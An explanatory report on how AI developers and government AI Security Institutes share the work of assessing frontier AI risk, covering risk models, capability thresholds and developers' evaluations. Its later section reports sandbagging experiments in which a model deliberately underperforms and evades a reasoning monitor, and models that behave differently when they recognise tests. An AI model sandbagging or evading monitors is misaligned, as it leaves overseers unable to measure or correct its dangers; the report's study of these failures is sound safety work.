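# How AI developers and government AI Security Institutes divide the work of assessing AI risk

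## Background: how AI risk is assessed and who assesses it

AI risk assessment means estimating how much harm an AI system could lead to and how likely that harm is. Two kinds of organisation do much of this work for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The companies that develop the models test them before and after release. Government bodies, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, run their own tests and advise officials on the results. These bodies have changed names several times, so "the institutes" here refers to all of them.

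Suppose a company finds that its new model can discover flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them. How dangerous the release would be also depends on who would want to use the model this way and whether they could already get the same help from another tool. It depends, too, on how quickly hospitals and water companies repair flaws once someone finds them, and how much damage follows when they are too slow. Another question is how much extra danger the public will accept in return for a model that helps defenders find the same flaws first. The company can test the model on its own computers, but it knows much less about the attackers and their targets, and it arguably shouldn't decide on the public's behalf how much danger is acceptable.

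### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do, and a capability evaluation tests it, for example with a set of chemistry questions or a practice network for the model to break into. Capability is different from risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two definitions of risk from international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writers of safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition. Under the general definition, a delayed product launch is a risk to the company and can be listed in the same risk register as an attack on a hospital.

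Under the safety definition, a test score alone does not determine how risky a model is. The cyber model would pose less risk if anyone could already download an equally able one and most organisations fixed their software within days. It would pose more risk, with the same score, if no other model came close and repairs took months. The conditions that differ between these cases (attackers, targets, defences and other available tools) can be called the risk landscape.

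The comparison also depends on safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal, or less likely to cause harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. Releasing a moderately capable model with weak safeguards could well be more dangerous than releasing a more capable one with good safeguards.

### The five stages of risk management

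Engineers and safety regulators had procedures for assessing risk long before frontier AI. The details vary by industry, but Ziosi and colleagues find five core stages across the standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Each stage can be applied in turn to the cyber model.

In the planning stage, before any testing, the company decides what it is assessing, which might be the model alone or the model connected to tools that let it act on a network. It also identifies the likely users and sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. For the cyber model, a criterion might be that release should not noticeably raise the number of successful attacks on hospitals. Writing the criteria down early is useful because a company that chooses them after seeing the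 results, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to choose ones the model meets.

In the identification stage, the company lists what could go wrong and which existing controls could prevent or limit the harm. For example, a criminal gang might use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and run a copy without restrictions. The existing controls include the company's own safeguards and others it doesn't run, such as the hospital's backups.

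Analysis involves making estimates for those events. Ziosi and colleagues treat internal and external information gathering as separate tasks at this stage, and the cyber case shows why both are needed. The company's tests may show that the model exploits a given class of flaw nine times in ten. Estimating the likelihood of harm also requires knowing how many gangs are looking for such flaws and how many hospitals still run the affected software. Analysts often organise these estimates in a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from a model's abilities to harm, with an estimate for each step.

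The fourth stage is evaluation, which in risk management means comparing the estimated risk with the criteria from the planning stage and deciding whether it is acceptable. AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the analysis stage. A company can therefore run hundreds of these tests without ever deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is too high, the company mitigates it until it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by where they act. The company could remove exploit code from the training data, or train the finished model to refuse requests for it. It could build a system around the model that limits the strongest cyber functions to vetted security professionals. In the wider ecosystem, it could give maintainers of important software early access to the model, so that they can repair flaws before attackers can use it too.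 Ziosi and colleagues leave out responses that only shift or tolerate a risk, such as insurance, which might cover the company's losses but would not help the patients.

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and assume narrow, single-purpose systems. They also note that the practices developers have since worked out for themselves often fit poorly with established risk management. The main such practice is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first prominent example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

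These documents differ in detail and developers revise them often, but they share a core mechanism. The developer picks a few domains in which a model could contribute to severe harm, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each domain, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, the threshold might be the ability to attack a well-defended network from start to finish without expert help. The developer then tests its models as they improve. If the tests show that a model has reached the threshold, or if the developer can no longer rule that out, the stronger safeguards apply, and the developer holds back the release until they are ready. These safeguards might be tighter security around the model's weights and closer monitoring of users.

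A threshold of this kind saves a lot of work because the company does not have to estimate the risk of every model afresh. It decides once that ability above a certain level is unacceptable without certain safeguards, and from then on it only has to measure ability. But that decision depends on assumptions, which may be unwritten, about how many capable attackers there are and how quickly defenders make repairs. If criminals acquire better tools from elsewhere, or defenders get much faster, the risk at the same threshold changes, and capability tests will not detect the change.

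### What the institutes are

The UK founded the first institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI and three initial functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The government argued for a state body partly because most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

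In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team at the same time, which works with the Home Office, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

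The UK's AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has access to leading models before their release. It began in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *AI Security Institute* web page.

The American body started under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and assigned the centre to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity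 and chemical weapons.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre changed its name for a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date of the change is unclear, but it falls between 13 August, when a congressional letter still used the name CAISI, and 12 October, when Reuters used the new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 one almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

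CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At that point it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, had already written to Lutnick about both problems in August, noting that one director lost the job after four days. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders now report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring more influence and money. However, NIST announced that the centre, under its new name, has asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing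 a harmful task compared with not having the model.

Other governments have similar bodies. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists the Chinese AI Safety Network and a unit of the European Union's AI Office among the institutions that may play the same role. Several institutes cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which publishes shared practices for testing.

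Neither the British nor the American institute is a regulator, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model. By contrast, the US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News. The British institute can run somewhat similar tests on AI systems, but it sets no standards. Under its founding paper, it cannot certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. CAISI, the American institute, works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the British institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase.

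### The proposed division of labour

Developers and the institutes each see only part of the risk, which suggests a way to divide the work. Developers would report what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and the institutes would describe the risk landscape, using what governments know about attackers, targets and defences. Public authorities would decide how much risk is acceptable, and release decisions would depend on all of this.

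This is largely a proposal, and current practice only partly matches it. Much of what the institutes publish is capability testing, the same kind of evidence that developers produce. A recent American example is DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. These results are useful, but they don't show who would ask such questions or what they could do with the answers. Government officials did choose chemistry as the subject, which fits the proposal.

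Other parts of the proposed role already exist, including the British team on criminal misuse and CAISSI's remit to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and study the adoption of foreign AI systems. Some of the institutes' capability tests also provide information about the landscape. When the AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. For the company with the new cyber model, the more recent gap is a rough estimate of how long its safeguards can keep the ability from people who would rather download a model than open an account.

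## Why a capability result is only one input to a risk estimate

The company with the new cyber model knows how often its model can exploit a certain class of flaw. It needs a risk model to turn that rate into an estimate of harm.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out the steps that lead to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. On this view, a capability score is one input to a risk model. The model's output has to be expressed in terms of harm and likelihood, because a decision-maker needs to weigh both.

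### Building a risk model

The most detailed public method for modelling AI risk comes from the non-profit SaferAI, where most of the Touzet group also work. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first choose a scenario with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For example, a small criminal gang might break into mid-sized companies through outdated software and lock their files for ransom. The standard lists of attackers, targets and methods in cybersecurity give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so Murray and colleagues keep those that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to make easier. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites.

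Next, the analyst breaks the scenario into events that experts could estimate separately. How finely to break it up is a matter of judgement. A narrow step, such as gaining administrator rights on a network, is easier to match to a specific test. But every split leaves out some route a real attacker could take, and two experts may picture different routes when they estimate the same step. Their combined figures may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

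The analyst then sets a baseline, the situation with which to compare the AI model's added risk. Murray and colleagues use a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, though other baselines are possible. They fill it in from crime statistics and past cases. After that they estimate how an AI model of a given ability would change each number, and combine the results. For deliberate misuse, the combination is a multiplication:

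**expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success**

"Expected" here means the average over many possible years. A single year could turn out much better or much worse.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of ransomware attack 10 times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $0.5m. That makes 50 successes out of 1,000 attempts, and a baseline loss of $25m a year. The company then tests its model and concludes that groups using it would succeed 8% of the time. There would be 80 successes, and the loss would rise to $40m. The extra $15m is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to the baseline.

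The company isn't certain about the 8%, so it runs more tests and narrows the figure to between 7% and 9%, which puts the loss between $35m and $45m. But suppose nobody has a good count of the groups, and there could be anywhere from 50 to 400. At a success rate of 8%, the loss could then be anything from $20m to $160m. Even if better tests confirmed that the rate was exactly 8%, this range would not shrink, because testing a model doesn't measure how many criminal groups there are.

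The company can estimate the relative change in losses without knowing how many criminal groups there are. Going from 5% to 8% raises the loss by 60%, whether there are 50 groups or 400. But that increase is an extra $7.5m a year with 50 groups and an extra $60m with 400. Someone deciding whether the model's benefits justify its release could reasonably answer differently in the two cases.

Even the 60% figure assumes that the other factors don't change. If the model also saves the groups so much work that each makes 15 attempts instead of 10, the loss is $60m, more than double the baseline. Safeguards could reduce the loss. If the company's checks on its users keep half of the 100 groups from using the model, and every group makes 10 attempts, fifty groups succeed 8% of the time and fifty stay at 5%, for a loss of $32.5m. That assumes the excluded groups can't find a comparable model elsewhere,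 which the company's tests also don't cover.

### A ransomware estimate from published data

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The one it describes in full is close to the invented example. In it, gangs of about ten people exploit flaws in internet-facing software to get into companies with 75 to 250 employees. They copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline, without AI, is 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8m of harm per success. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $102m of harm a year.

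Hardly any of these figures is a direct observation. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues start with affiliates, the crews that use a larger criminal operation's ransomware and share the proceeds with it. LockBit, an operation that police disrupted in February 2024, had 193 affiliates at its peak. The researchers assume that the three largest operations have 150 each and five others have 50 each, which gives 700. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of the gangs target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. With the other factors held fixed, the estimated yearly loss is about $10m at the low end of that range and about $410m at the high end.

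Murray and colleagues calculate the number of attempts in three ways. Based on the working hours of a ten-person gang, it is about 150 a year. Dividing known successes per criminal by an assumed success rate gives 350. A gang that needs one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated would have to make about 400. They settle on 200, giving most weight to the working hours. The two higher figures depend on a guess at the success rate, so an error in that guess would also affect the estimated number of attempts.

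The chance of success comes from a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and leave out any that an attack could succeed without. For each step they estimate the chance that it works, given that the steps before it have worked:

| Step in the attack | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
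| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting the data | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the malicious code | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying the nine chances gives an overall chance of 6.4%. An impressive test result on one step can have a much smaller effect on this figure. If an AI model made getting into the network certain, the overall chance would rise only to about 10.7%, because the attack could still fail at any of the eight other steps. Small improvements across all the steps can have a larger effect. If a model raised each of the nine chances by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the overall chance would more than double, to about 15%. A company that tested one skill at a time might overestimate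 the risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

Harm per success has two parts, the ransom and the cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues estimate that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000, or an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery adds about $650,000, including lost business. So roughly four fifths of the harm comes from recovery, which depends on things like whether the company kept usable backups.

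As a check, they calculate the criminal incomes that these numbers imply. If all the criminals earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600m a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2024 total at $813m. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check only tests the product of several guesses, so it would miss errors that cancel out. For example, twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same income.

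### Estimating what AI adds

No dataset links an AI model's test scores to the number of successful ransomware attacks, so experts have to estimate the link. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tried this with one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and one risk factor. The nine cyber risk models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

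The researchers show an expert one of these tasks and ask, roughly: if this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a gang with full access to the model could carry out a given step? The expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers feed the final answers into a simulation that draws values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

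This is slow work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and asking it for the same kinds of estimate. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

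With AI models as capable as the best of October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a higher chance of success, or greater damage. Capability tests are most directly relevant to the chance of success, so they would miss a large part of the change in several scenarios.

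The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that 2025 tools would get in the way of highly skilled attackers. But the estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous.

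The simulated experts put the most likely yearly loss from ransomware against smaller companies at about $103m with 2025 AI. Their 90% range was about $9m to $1.7bn, a factor of nearly 200. For a hypothetical AI model able to solve even the hardest benchmark tasks, their most likely figure was $196m and the range was $30m to $2.9bn. Today's best models are probably closer to that hypothetical model than to 2025 AI. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

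Most of this disagreement was about quantities. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed more with each other about quantities, and that disagreement grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the pattern matches the invented example, in that a benchmark result brought people closer to agreement on whether an attack would work than on how many attacks there would be.

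The experts' reasons help to explain why, since they concern questions that more hacking tests would not settle. Some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade is social and financial. LockBit, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI model that writes excellent exploit code doesn't help with that. Others replied that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. The experts agreed that AI could automate much of the labour, but weren't sure that gangs would want to attack more often if doing so drew police attention. Several thought the size of the ransom depended on what the victim could afford and on its policy about paying.

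The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, with no safeguards, and don't account for defenders improving their methods in response. Even the baseline without AI is uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If nobody has tried an attack yet, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

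### Starting from attackers' costs

Google DeepMind instead starts from the time, money and skill that an attack requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in these requirements for stages that used to be demanding. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If an AI model does much of that work, an attack that only a well-funded group could afford may become worthwhile for a poorer one. In the formula, this can raise the number of attackers and attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

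Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the expensive stages of cyberattacks by reviewing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in them, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used incident records from Mandiant, Google's security and incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. From this they identified seven typical attack patterns, including phishing, malware and denial of service, and looked for the bottlenecks in each. They compare the patterns to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. An assessor could track how much AI lowers the cost of these same patterns over time to see whether attacks in general are getting cheaper.

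Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at that time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. The model is now well out of date, which dates that conclusion too. A more lasting finding is that most cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected stages such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection, where AI also showed promise for attackers.

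Google can see many attackers because it has an incident-response business that investigates break-ins, and it can watch how known hacking groups use Gemini. Murray and colleagues, who relied on public sources, say that access to data like Google's would improve their baselines. But most AI developers don't have an incident-response business, and even Google's records are a partial sample. They are likely to miss criminals who use other companies' models and attack organisations that never call in an investigator.

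### Do the numbers give false precision?

The range from $9m to $1.7bn is so wide that readers may object that the whole exercise is guesswork made to look precise. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give a number too much weight because it looks exact. A minister who hears "$103m" may remember that figure and forget the range. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

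The methods of risk modelling are also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. This is awkward for companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Part of the difficulty is that the classic techniques come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a reactor could fail before they build it. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything. Several of the people who wrote the paper also worked on the SaferAI risk models, so its criticisms come partly from within the field.

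The best reply is that capability thresholds already depend heavily on the same guesses, as the invented example shows. Suppose society will accept a yearly loss of at most $50m from this kind of attack. With 100 groups, the loss reaches $50m when the success rate is 10%, so the threshold should be 10%. With 50 groups, it could be 20%. With 400, it would have to be 2.5%, which is below the rate that criminals already achieve without AI, so society would have to rethink the $50m limit. A company that sets its threshold at 10% has assumed that there are about 100 groups, even if nobody there has thought about it. Writing that assumption down lets a police analyst point out if it is wrong.

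There is a little evidence that experts catch such errors. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three, but this was one person in a field with plenty of data, so it doesn't prove much. They also point out that numerical forecasts are easier to check afterwards. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, the model is wrong somewhere, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

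The reply shows that thresholds are no more soundly based than explicit estimates, but not that the estimates are good. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours, and the industry has had decades to refine its methods and learn from accidents. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data. The lack of recent attacks with biological weapons puts an upper limit on the baseline, but it is little help in predicting who might try if the work became easier.

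On balance, the objection is a good reason not to approve or block a release because of a single dollar figure, but a much weaker reason not to use a risk model to find out which unknown matters most. In the ransomware case, even very rough numbers make it fairly clear that a better count of gangs would narrow the estimate more than another round of hacking tests.

### Who can supply each input

The final input to a release decision is how much harm is acceptable, which can't be settled with data. Touzet and colleagues leave that question to policymakers, saying it calls for democratic deliberation. They sketch one possible arrangement in which regulators require developers to build risk models, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

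The table below sorts the inputs by who can supply them. Some are facts, so nobody has the authority to decide them, although police, defenders and developers can all act to change them. The table does not show how much governments actually know about attackers and targets, and "in part" covers a wide range.

| Input | Who can observe it directly | Who can only guess | Who has the authority to decide it |
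|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI model can do in tests | The developer, and external assessors with access | Everyone else | The developer, within the law, since it chooses what to build |
| How well safeguards keep attackers from using the model | The developer, in part, for its own service | Outsiders without access; everyone, once attackers can run their own copy | The developer, within the law |
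| Number of attackers and attempts | Police, intelligence agencies and incident-response firms, in part | Most developers | Nobody: it is a fact |
| Chance of success against real targets | Victims and investigators, for past attacks they detect | Developers, who have to extrapolate from tests | Nobody, though organisations choose their own defences and regulators can set minimum standards |
| Harm per success | Victims and their insurers | Developers, and governments when victims don't report | Nobody, for the size of the loss; public authorities, for which harms should count |
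| Other tools available to attackers | Anyone, for public AI models; investigators, in part, for criminal tools | Developers, for rivals' unreleased models | Nobody: many separate developers and sellers determine it |
| How much harm is acceptable | Nobody: it is a value judgement | Developers, when they try to anticipate what the public would accept | Legislatures and the public bodies they authorise |

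## What developers' own evaluations can and cannot establish

A developer knows more than any outsider about what its model can do and how well the safeguards work. But its account still involves a fair amount of judgement, some of it about attackers and laboratories that the company has never observed.

### What developers are best placed to know

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which helps it judge whether the model has already seen the answers to a test. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built one set of hacking tasks entirely from software flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

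Developers also have models that nobody else can try. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Companies can also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests and so reveal abilities that refusals hide in the public version. Outsiders can use these versions only if the company lets them, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

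The developer also designs the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can see how often the restrictions interrupt its customers. When it launched an earlier version, Fable 5, it reported that the restrictions triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests.

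### One evaluation, from threat to threshold

OpenAI's biological tests of Astra are a good example of how an evaluation starts from a threat. OpenAI's framework sets its "High" threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help is measured against the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks.

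OpenAI can't safely test directly whether its model would help novices make a weapon, because it would have to watch them try. It hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by doing experiments and rarely write down, so it tests whether the model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It also takes account of outside testing and earlier studies of uplift in laboratory work.

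Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation. A model that has an ability can still score badly if testers give it poor instructions or the wrong tools. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software but still describes its results as a lower bound, since someone with more time or a better method might get better results from the model.

Refusals complicate this, because a model that declines to answer dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. It compares the results with the scores of human experts:

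| Test | Threshold, based on experts | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct, but only two if they don't. The difference comes from the 60-question multiple-choice test, where Astra gets 54 questions right if refusals count and 38 if they don't. It fully or partly declined the other 16, and would have needed to answer ten of them correctly to reach the threshold. Testing a helpful-only version could help settle whether Astra would have done so, and OpenAI did use one for some of its more demanding tests.

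OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are close to saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between strong models. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution and notes that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

The higher, "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In the tests for this, the model has to predict the results of biological experiments. In one, Astra predicted how small changes to a human protein affect its function. It scored 0.40, below the test's threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says this threshold was difficult to set and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's measured score was therefore compared with an informed opinion about how good a model would have to be before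 it became dangerous. Astra was below the thresholds on all four current tests of this kind, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology.

In cybersecurity, however, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

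OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes running the test again with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of ability. The step from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems still takes some judgement, though in this case the judgement led to stricter safeguards. The following table separates the tests from the judgements in several of OpenAI's main claims:

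| OpenAI's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Astra scored 48.4% on finding errors in unpublished procedures | A test |
| Laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice | Judgement about the outside world, which OpenAI calls a hypothesis |
| A score of 0.60 on the protein test would point towards Critical ability | Judgement, informed by a survey of experts |
| Astra can break out of a hardened browser | A test |
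| Astra can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems | Tests on a few systems, extended by judgement |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions | A test |
| The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Tests of the safeguards, and judgement about attackers and acceptable risk |

The release depended on the claim that the safeguards were sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement on the previous model's 59%, but the protection this gives depends on how persistent attackers are. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is different, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring to the model's refusals.

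### How capability tests go wrong

Astra's recall of a published flaw is an example of contamination, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Tests can also contain hints. OpenAI has retired a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

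Errors in the other direction are more worrying for safety. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that its evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

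The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could have dangerous abilities that the developer misses before release. Developers have full access to their models, so they are more likely than outsiders to notice this, but they can still miss it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" standard

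With errors possible in both directions, a developer may not be able to tell which side of a threshold its model is on. Anthropic had this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold either. It still applied the stronger safeguards when it released the model, including filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

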